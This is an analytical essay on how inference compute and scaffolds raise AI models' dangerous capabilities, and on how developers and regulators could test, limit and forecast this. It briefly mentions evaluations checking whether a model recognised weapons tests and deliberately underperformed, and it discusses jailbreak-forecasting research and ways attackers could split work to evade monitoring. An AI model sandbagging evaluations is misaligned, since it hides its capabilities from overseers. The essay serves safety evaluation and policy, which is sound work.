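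With Gemini 3, Google presented Deep Think as part of the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) calls it "an optional setting" that improves performance on complex problems at inference time.

In February 2026, Google announced much higher scores for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think and released it to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected programmers. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the technical document for the upgrade, explains how the company measured performance in mathematics, programming and science, but gives no results on dangerous capabilities. Most of the scores it lists are single-attempt (pass@1) scores, which give little idea of the compute used if the mode can pursue many lines of reasoning within one attempt. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but goes from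 Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 without one for the upgrade.

Critics noticed the missing card immediately. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, argued that it creates a bad incentive if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny that companies publishing nothing avoid. Google corrected its first public statement, then said its framework didn't require a separate assessment, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would publish the results soon.

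The results came with the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then it was clear that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running 3.1 Pro, whose weights were newer than those of Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers had therefore been using new weights before Google published any safety results for them. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles suggest that the new weights also accounted for most of the improvement:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score |
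|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | February 2026 | 84.6% |

Deep Think's score rose by almost 40 points between November and February. But 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, which added only 7.5 points and removed about a third of the remaining errors.

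For the 3.1 Pro card, Google ran a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached the alert threshold for hacking but stayed below all the other alert thresholds and every critical level. Google tested the model's hacking ability with and without Deep Think. After accounting for the cost of inference, it found that the model did "considerably worse" with the mode on, and showed no higher capability even with large amounts of inference. A mode that does well on puzzles evidently doesn't always help an agent break into computers, so a developer that tests only the setting that uses the most compute may miss the most dangerous one.

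Google DeepMind also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research benchmark, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The card has no score for 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the mode. It also doesn't list the tokens, attempts or dollars used to get any of its risk results.

### Brown's reply to the critics

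Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were "missing the point". He argued that capabilities well beyond Deep Think's were "already available to anyone willing to scaffold a system together" and pay for more inference. If so, the original tests of the underlying model were incomplete. They should have measured what it could do with a very good scaffold and, say, $1,000 of inference. If they had, releasing Deep Think would have changed little except to make a good scaffold easier for casual users to get.

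Poetiq's scaffold supports Brown's argument because it shows that, at least on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, outsiders had already built something better and cheaper than the official mode of November 2025.

The argument doesn't fit the February upgrade, though, because outsiders had no access to 3.1 Pro's weights and could not have built the same system from Gemini 3 Pro. Brown made it when the upgrade looked like a new way of running an old model. The argument holds for high-effort modes in general only if the developer's method is no better than the public ones at the same cost, so that a good original test already covers the mode. If the method is better, the mode needs its own test because no outsider could have matched it.

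Developers could check this fairly cheaply by running the new mode and the best public scaffold on harmless benchmarks at the same cost. If the new mode scored clearly higher, they could repeat the dangerous-capability tests. The harmless benchmarks would have to resemble the dangerous tasks, since Deep Think's lead on puzzles didn't extend to hacking.

Convenience also matters more than Brown's reply suggests. A person who wants to spend $1,000 on one question may first need weeks of engineering to build a scaffold that uses the money well. A button removes that work for every subscriber, including those who could never have built the scaffold.

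### What developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can judge these arguments only if developers publish the budgets behind their results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had disclosed by July 2025. Three had reported no dangerous-capability tests, and two had reported tests without mentioning extra tools or parallel attempts. The most detailed entry listed pass@12 for hacking exercises, often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks, and the most common of 32 answers for multiple-choice questions about biological risks. These figures don't show how long each attempt could run.

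Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, four months later, was more informative. The agent could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. It had 10 to 200 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and a challenge counted as solved if one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It took unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts kept both in the total because they concluded that it could probably have solved them properly.

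The model solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, and Google cited this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts, which was between 10 and 200. If a challenge is unsolved after 200 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below 1.5%. After only 10 independent failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 26%.

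For RE-Bench, Google DeepMind specified that the agent had 16 attempts of two hours each per task, with the best score counting on most tasks. Google made 24 runs and repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them to estimate the result and its uncertainty. Readers can therefore tell that the score represents 32 hours of work per task. The test would be worth repeating with more hours, because METR staff found that scores on this benchmark kept rising with repeated attempts.

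Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate ones on elicitation for hacking and for manipulation. Another section covers whether the model recognised weapons-related tests and deliberately did badly in them, which would give it a low score at any inference budget.

### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Both put the heaviest duties on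 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These totals leave out the compute that users spend. This makes little difference for the strongest models, because their training compute alone exceeds the threshold. It matters more for models below the threshold, such as Ord's hypothetical model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. Building a scaffold also adds nothing to the total, because it uses no training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so building a scaffold would not usually trigger those duties.

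The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. It could therefore respond if extra inference made a smaller model dangerous, but it would have to act case by case, and probably after people had shown what the model could do.

Replacing training compute with inference compute as the legal trigger wouldn't be easy. A developer knows how much compute it used in training by the time it releases a model, but inference compute depends on millions of users and keeps growing after release. Two models with the same total inference compute could also pose very different risks if one used it to answer a billion simple questions and the other used it on a few attempts at a cyberattack.

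### The EU Code of Practice

The EU is more specific about inference for models above the threshold. In July 2025, it published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists test-time compute, along with scaffolds and tools, among the things testers should adjust to avoid underestimating a model. Under the Code, testers should be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about, and developers should give them enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

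The Code also requires a safety margin, which should allow for imperfect elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Developers should run lighter tests at points they choose in a model's life, and the Code gives inference compute as one possible basis for choosing those points. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months.

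As written, the Code addresses later capability gains more directly than Google's framework does. A signatory can't assume that a model is safe just because its weights haven't changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn such duties into company policy, with sections on adequate resources for evaluations, monitoring after release and updates to model reports.

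The Code's main weakness is that it doesn't specify an inference budget either. A developer must meet the state of the art in elicitation, so it may have to argue with the AI Office over whether 10 million tokens was enough. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can propose other ways to do so.

California's SB 53 largely lets companies decide whether a new high-effort mode requires a new report. A large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and its framework must explain how it decides what is substantial. Version 3.1 of Google's framework ties "substantial modification" to its two-part test for a new assessment. Whether an upgrade like Deep Think's needs a new report in California could therefore depend on Google's own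 judgement of how much it adds to the risk.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to test each model at several budgets and publish the full curve of performance against budget. This would reveal abilities like those that UK AISI saw only at higher budgets. Testers can read the results for smaller budgets from the same long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, which reduces the extra work.

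Testing at the largest budget is still expensive, and someone has to choose that budget. If scores are still rising there, the developer knows that the result is too low but not by how much, unless it can project the curve further. The curve also covers only the scaffolds that the testers tried. These problems are reasons to add a margin to the result. They aren't reasons to use a single score instead, because it has the same problems and they are harder to see.

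Piochi (2026) proposes that developers declare a maximum inference budget. In the simplest version, a developer would state the largest budget at which it had tested the model, enforce that limit on its own service, and test again before raising it. This would connect the safety test to what customers can do, which a phrase like "appropriate inference compute" doesn't.

Limits on inference compute are hard to enforce. A provider can easily limit one request, but a user can save the model's progress and continue in another. A user could also open twenty accounts with a limit of 50 million tokens each and use a billion tokens in total. A limit on each customer's total token use would be harder to evade if the company checked identities, but it would also stop ordinary work. Epoch AI's software projects, for example, used budgets of a billion tokens per attempt and posed no danger. A company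 could exempt customers it has vetted, or apply the limit only to conversations about hacking or biology, but both approaches would depend on the company correctly judging who is asking and why.

Developers could instead base the test budget on the attacker's resources. Google has done some of the research needed to do this for hacking. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts how much each phase had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. A tester could use the total cost of an attack as the budget. If a realistic attacker has $20,000 and tokens cost $1 per million, the test should allow for 20 billion tokens, divided between long runs and repeated attempts in whatever way works best.

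This ties the number to an actual danger, but estimates of an attacker's budget are uncertain, and governments can spend almost without limit. The budget also goes out of date. If token prices halve, the same attacker can buy 40 billion tokens, and the developer has to test again even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing the cost of AI with that of human experts can also mislead. An AI that costs more than a skilled hacker doesn't save the average attacker any money, but it could be decisive for someone no skilled hacker would agree to help.

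Goemans and colleagues favor monitoring after release, including by cloud computing companies. A developer that hosts its own model can look for accounts that make thousands of attempts at one suspicious task and cut them off. It can also follow published scaffolds and benchmark results, and retest when someone gets far more out of the model than the developer's testers did. Monitoring works better than the other remedies against methods invented after release. But it starts to work only once the capability is in use, legitimate heavy users can look much like attackers, and a careful attacker can divide the work among several accounts and providers.

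### Open-weight models

Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model. Once people can download the weights, nobody can enforce a declared maximum inference budget on a private computer, and the developer can't see prompts or close accounts. Google DeepMind also warns that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards trained into the model.

Cloud companies could still notice a customer who rents a very large number of chips, but many dangerous uses would be too small to stand out. At the prices AISI collected, 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200. When a customer runs a private copy of a model, the cloud company also sees much less than a developer would, unless it inspects the customer's work, which many businesses would not accept. People who own enough hardware can run the model without a cloud company.

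Tests at several budgets and tests based on an attacker's resources work for open-weight models, because they take place before release and require no control over users afterwards. They have to be more demanding than for a hosted model. Testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might, and use the cost of running it on rented or private hardware where that is lower than the advertised price. The margin for later gains also has to be larger, because the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model after release, as it could with a hosted one. If someone finds a much better scaffold a year later, the developer can only warn the people who may need to defend themselves.

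## Forecasting when users could push a released model past a risk threshold

A pre-release forecast of when users could push a model past a risk threshold would help a developer decide whether to publish the weights and, if the developer hosts the model, when to retest it.

### What goes into the forecast

A model's weights *w* stay fixed after release, so its effective capability, *E(w, B, t)*, can change only with the compute budget *B* and the date *t*. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how success rises with compute under today's methods, how much compute a relevant user can use on one task, and how quickly methods improve.

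A simple way to combine these estimates is to treat a better method as a larger budget. If a new scaffold gets the same results with half the tokens, it has in effect doubled every user's budget. Let *B₀* be the tokens a relevant user can afford for one run today, and *B\** the tokens at which the model reaches the threshold with today's methods. Let *h* be the factor by which the user's affordable tokens grow each year, and *m* the yearly factor gained from better methods. The model then crosses the threshold for that user after this many years:

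*years = ln(B\* / B₀) / ln(h × m)*

If *B₀* already exceeds *B\**, the user can cross the threshold on release day. The formula assumes that new methods only save tokens, but some may solve tasks that were previously unsolvable at any budget.

A forecast depends as much on which user it assumes as on the capability curve. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers are shifting from looking for a model's absolute ceiling to asking what "an actor with given resources" could elicit over a given period. McFadyen and colleagues add that both ends of the curve are useful for this, because results at large budgets show what a well-funded group could do and results at small budgets show what almost anyone could do.

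### A worked example

AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose that the risk threshold is a 50% success rate on a single run, and that each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points to the model's success rate.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂ 25, or 4.64, doublings. The model gains 25 points over that range, or 5.4 points per doubling. The remaining 20 points would take another 3.7 doublings, which puts the threshold at about 660 million tokens. A modest change in the slope moves this a long way:

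| Slope | Points per doubling | Tokens needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | 3.8 | about 2 billion |
| As measured | 5.4 | about 660 million |
| 30% higher | 7.0 | about 360 million |

The estimated slope could plausibly be off by 30%. Suppose testers made 100 independent runs and 25 of them succeeded between 2 million and 50 million tokens. The standard error on that 25-point gain would be 4.3 points, or 17% of the slope, so the slope would be off by 30% or more in about one test out of twelve. Runs on the same few tasks aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

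A determined user could afford any of these budgets. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. At that rate, a run of 660 million tokens would cost less than $800, and a run of 2 billion would cost less than $2,400.

The 50% threshold also makes sense only if failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker. Someone who can retry safely and recognise success has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, even if each run has only a 30% chance of success.

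### Other curves through the same points

The straight line can't be right everywhere, because it gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and passes 100% at about 400 billion. The true curve has to bend at both ends, and testers can't tell where from two measurements.

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, describes two common patterns. In one, the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of spending, as above. In the other it follows a power law, so that each doubling multiplies the score by a constant factor. METR adds that there may be no consistent relationship at all. Another natural choice is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a ceiling. All the curves in this table pass exactly through 5% and 30%:

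| Curve | Success at 10 million tokens | Tokens needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12.2% | 125 million |
| S-shaped, ceiling 100% | 13.1% | 180 million |
| S-shaped, ceiling 60% | 13.9% | 430 million |
| Straight line | 17.5% | 660 million |
| S-shaped, ceiling 52% | 14.3% | 2 billion |
| Any curve with a plateau below 50% | – | never |

The S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% can reach the risk threshold with fewer tokens than the straight line, even though it eventually flattens, as real curves do. A model that succeeds only 30% of the time may still be on the steep part of its curve, in which case the S-shaped curve needs about a quarter as many tokens as the straight line.

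A third measurement, of a few hundred runs at 10 million tokens, could distinguish the straight line from the others, but it would not reliably distinguish a ceiling of 52% from one of 100%. The expected results for those two ceilings would be 14.3% and 13.1%, and even with 3,000 runs the standard error would be half of that difference. Testers therefore learn about a plateau mainly by running the model near it.

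Some evidence suggests that capability flattens as a single run gets longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scores them with Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a user who draws ten times as many attempts is ten times as likely to have the best one. In single runs, the agents kept improving throughout the range, but their gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined. A line fitted to the middle of such a curve would overestimate what a very long single run can do. However, a user who can recognise the best solution could start again once the gain fell below 400 points, so effective capability need not flatten as much as it does in a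 single run.

The slope of score against inference budget also depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model's weights. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which an agent estimates redshift, a measure used in astronomy. The task is scored by R², where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information about the task, a larger budget lowered the score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the agent pursued a wrong approach further. When the researchers gave the agent an extra page of instructions describing the interface, the larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. A forecaster who had measured only the agent without those instructions would have projected a decline.

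METR points out a related problem with reading a whole curve from one set of long runs. Agents may plan differently depending on their token limit, as people do when they have a week instead of a day. If so, the first 2 million tokens of a 50-million-token run aren't equivalent to a run with a 2-million-token limit. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

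Researchers have tested projections most thoroughly for repeated attempts at the same task. The standard pass@k estimator works only when testers have made at least *k* attempts per task, so predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from only ten attempts requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assumed that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. They fitted the parameters directly to the number of successes and failures on each task. They also made more attempts at hard tasks by always choosing the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

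The researchers tested the predictions on existing collections with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. They applied each method to a small sample of the attempts and compared its predictions with the rest. Extending a power law fitted to the first part of the curve worked badly and often gave success rates above 100%. An earlier method, which fitted the spread of difficulty across problems, consistently underestimated success at large *k*, which in a safety test would make a model look safer than it is. The new method came closest to the true values across models and datasets. For some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower, so its typical error was about three times smaller.

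The errors are easier to interpret in a simulation from the same paper. With 256 attempts spread over 64 simulated problems, the new method predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the earlier method. This was close to a best case, because the simulation drew success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. That is a beta distribution, so the method's main assumption was exactly true.

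Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much depends on that assumption. If testers make *n* attempts per task, they can't determine the average success rate after more than *n* attempts, even with unlimited tasks, except in special cases. Singh and Singh construct two sets of tasks that give identical results with 64 attempts per task. In one, the share left unsolved after *k* attempts falls slowly, as 1/(*k* + 1), and in the other it eventually falls exponentially. Testers would need more attempts per task to tell the two sets apart, however many tasks they added.

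They also prove a simple bound. Ignoring sampling error, if a share *u* of the tasks remains unsolved after *n* attempts, then the share unsolved after a larger number *k* satisfies:

*u^(k/n) ≤ share unsolved after k attempts ≤ u*

Suppose a test of dangerous tasks leaves 90% of them unsolved after 16 attempts each. After 1,000 attempts, the unsolved share could be as low as 0.1%, if all the tasks are equally hard, or as high as 90%, if the unsolved ones are impossible. Counting how many attempts succeeded on each task usually narrows this range, though sometimes not by much. In real data from four model-benchmark pairs, Singh and Singh found that 16 attempts per task left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors of 1.5 to more than 2,600. On the MATH benchmark, 64 attempts reduced the uncertainty to about 3%.

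Large ratios can exaggerate the practical error. On a set of grade-school problems, the beta method underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. But only one of the 127 problems was hard, so the true failure rate was about 0.2%, and the forecast success rate was off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Averages like this matter less when a regulator is concerned about a single dangerous task. If that is the only task the model fails, an 85-fold error in the chance of failing it is serious.

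Both papers assume that attempts are independent and that each task's success rate stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, so their analysis doesn't cover most agent scaffolds.

### Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour

A developer might also want to know whether any of a million users will find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from a few hundred prompts. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one response to it contains the harmful behaviour. A prompt that seems to fail may still have a small but nonzero *p*, which testers can measure before anything has gone wrong.

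The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and uses only the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of rare extremes, such as record floods) implies that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted that line and extended it to predict the score of the most effective prompt in a much larger set.

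Tests of the method covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute to measure.

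The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Among misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

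Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Their work therefore supports forecasts about many users trying similar things, but is little help in forecasting what one user could achieve by spending weeks improving an attack.

### Long runs

The worked example projects the results of long agent runs, and no comparable error figure exists yet for that kind of projection. AISI lists whether runs at lower budgets can predict performance at high budgets as an open question, and says it is developing methods for this. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. With such a budget, testers could tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an early cutoff. AISI hasn't published an error rate for either approach.

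AISI could run a first check without new runs, because it already has results up to 50 million tokens for many models. It could set aside the results above 5 million tokens, project the curves from the rest up to 50 million, and report how far each projection missed. That would test a tenfold extrapolation, slightly less than the 13-fold one in the worked example.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats a run that hits its limit as censored and calculates an upper bound on how many steps an agent will need to complete a task, with a guarantee on how often the bound holds. The upper bound helps a company plan its spending, but a safety tester needs a lower bound, the smallest budget at which an attacker might succeed.

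### What the same weights will cost

The second part of the forecast is the budget, which can easily be badly wrong if it uses the wrong price trend. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 per year. This estimate is fragile, because a weighted average gives a factor of about 32,000 per year, or 27 after excluding one score level that the expensive early model o1 distorted.

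In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline, by a factor of five to ten per year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running whole benchmarks instead of the price per token, to account for newer models using more tokens.

Both estimates track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score, usually a new one, so they show how quickly a capability becomes cheaper for the world in general. The owner of an old model's weights benefits from only part of this decline, and Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown gives an idea of how much. They attribute a factor of about 1.3 per year to cheaper hardware and about 3 to better algorithms, which leaves roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for competition between providers. The hardware savings apply to any weights, but most of the algorithmic gains probably don't carry over to old ones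 because they include better training data and more efficient model designs. Faster software for running models is an exception that can help old weights too.

The breakdown is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same figures and puts the algorithmic part at 3.2 times per year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. It cautions that this estimate comes from a small number of open models over a short period.

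The choice of trend changes the forecast enormously. Suppose a user can afford 200 million tokens per run today and needs 660 million. If the user's spending and methods stay the same, the wait depends only on how fast prices fall:

| Yearly fall in price | What it includes | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Hardware only | 4.5 years |
| 3.9 times | Hardware and all algorithmic progress | 10 months |
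| 5 to 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues' overall trend | 6 to 9 months |
| 73 times | Ruiloba Portilla's median | 3 months |

For unchanged weights, the answer should lie between the first two rows, probably nearer the first. A direct estimate would compare prices for the same model on different dates. Some of the data for this already exists in Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA Diamond dataset, which contains 138 prices for 93 models.

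Price trends matter mainly for users who are close to their spending limit. At less than $1.20 per million tokens, 200 million tokens cost less than $240, and many attackers could spend three times as much. For them, the forecast depends on how much they are willing to pay. METR also recommends counting all costs, not just tokens. Cheaper tokens may make little difference to an attacker who also has to rent servers or buy laboratory equipment.

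Open-weight and hosted models need different budget forecasts. With an open-weight model, several companies can compete to run it cheaply, anyone can buy hardware for it, and no one can withdraw it, so users' budgets tend to grow for as long as people use the model. With a hosted model, the provider sets the price, which it may never lower, and can limit how fast a customer uses tokens. For example, a limit of 20 million tokens per day would stretch a 660-million-token run to 33 days, unless the user spread the work over several accounts.

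A provider can retire a hosted model before users can push it past a risk threshold. If the forecast is that users will reach the threshold in three years and the provider will withdraw the model in two, users will never reach it with those weights, unless someone has stolen them. A firm retirement date is therefore a safety measure for a model just below a threshold, but it doesn't work if the weights are published, because the provider can't withdraw them.

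### How fast methods improve

The third part, *m*, has the weakest evidence. Scaffolds improve in jumps, and published gains often reflect both a better design and more spending. Anyone can copy a published design, so a single group can raise *m* for everyone.

A developer could estimate *m* by running the same old open-weight model every six months with the best new public scaffolds at the same cost. If the newest scaffold needed half as many tokens as last year's to reach the same score, *m* would be 2 for that year. Progress might be different the next year, but a forecast that uses past measurements is better than one that ignores improvements in methods.

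If *m* is 2 and the number of affordable tokens grows 1.3-fold per year as hardware prices fall, the user with 200 million tokens would reach the 50% threshold after 15 months. A slope 30% higher would shorten the wait to about 7 months, and a slope 30% lower would lengthen it to about 29 months.

### Testing small and projecting upward

Noam Brown proposes evaluating models by plotting performance against compute, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. Developers can't run every test at the largest budget an attacker might have, so in practice they would test at modest budgets, extrapolate the curve to larger ones, and state the uncertainty. In the worked example, a developer would report that the model reaches 30% at 50 million tokens and would reach 50% between 125 million and 2 billion, if it ever does. Even with such a wide range, this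 is much more informative than a score of 30% alone.

This approach can miss abilities that appear only in long runs. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer testing at 1, 3 and 10 million would have seen no completions and, by extending that trend, forecast none at larger budgets.

Forecasters can project progress from the number of completed steps, though early steps may be easier than later ones. On the same exercise, McFadyen and colleagues found that the average progress of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on it, stopped rising well short of the end. As another safeguard, forecasters can use the relation between tokens and human working time to make a rough estimate of how long a run has to be before testers can expect a first success.

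Projecting the curve also can't account for methods nobody has invented, so the forecast needs a separate allowance for *m*.

The most practical objection is that, as models work productively for longer, a proper test may outlast the period between finishing a model and replacing it. If 50 million tokens take one day, a run of 660 million takes 13 days and one of 2 billion takes 40. Testing is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold per year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

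Testers can save money by making fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Stopping early can miss rare successes, so the tool requires more data when a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time. Each run still takes as long as before.

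The time needed for long tests is a less serious problem than it looks because attackers have to wait too. If a dangerous task takes 40 days of continuous work, a user running the released model at the same speed and with the same method will also need at least 40 days. A developer that starts the run before release will have the result first. Long tests can continue after a hosted model launches, as long as the developer is prepared to restrict the model if the result is bad. With open weights, the result would come too late to change the decision to release them.

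### From a forecast to a margin or a retest date

A margin is the gain the developer expects users to make before the next test. In the worked example, suppose the relevant user can afford 200 million tokens, the developer tests at 50 million, and the next test is a year away. On release day, the user's budget is already two doublings above the test budget. Cheaper hardware and better methods, which together improve 2.6-fold per year, add another 1.4 doublings by the next test.

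Those 3.4 doublings add 18 points at 5.4 points per doubling, or 24 at the higher slope of 7.0. A developer that wants to stay below 50% for the year should therefore add safeguards if the model scores more than 32% at 50 million tokens, or more than 26% if it wants to allow for the steeper slope. AISI's hypothetical model scores 30%, so it would need safeguards only if the developer allows for the steeper slope.

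With the steeper slope, the user reaches 50% after about 7 months, so the developer should retest before then rather than wait for the central estimate of 15 months. A large price cut or a much better scaffold would require an even earlier retest.

The uncertainty about the curve's shape matters more than either date. If the curve is a power law or an S-shape with a ceiling of 100%, this user is already past 50% at 200 million tokens on release day. The developer could check by testing at that budget, where fifty runs would cost less than $12,000 at AISI's highest price and give a standard error of about seven points. That is enough to tell the power law's 65% from the straight line's 41%, though not the S-shaped curve's 51%. When a forecast depends this much on the curve's shape, a few runs at a high token budget are more useful than a better statistical model of the cheaper runs.

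The right width for the margin depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm can delay a release and lose revenue, and stricter filters may turn away security researchers or biologists with legitimate work. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. If precautions cost $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm, they are worth taking whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above 5%. A developer using that rule may be right to act on forecasts that turn out wrong up to 19 times out of 20, even though its record will look poor.

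Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding in stages. They can first respond to a worrying projection with a longer test, which costs thousands of dollars. If that test confirms the projection, a hosted model's provider can tighten monitoring or restrict the relevant uses, then relax the restrictions if they prove unnecessary. A developer about to publish weights can't rely on this approach, because it can't undo the release if its forecast missed a crossing. It should therefore use the pessimistic end of the forecast and project over many years, assuming that attackers' budgets grow and their methods improve.
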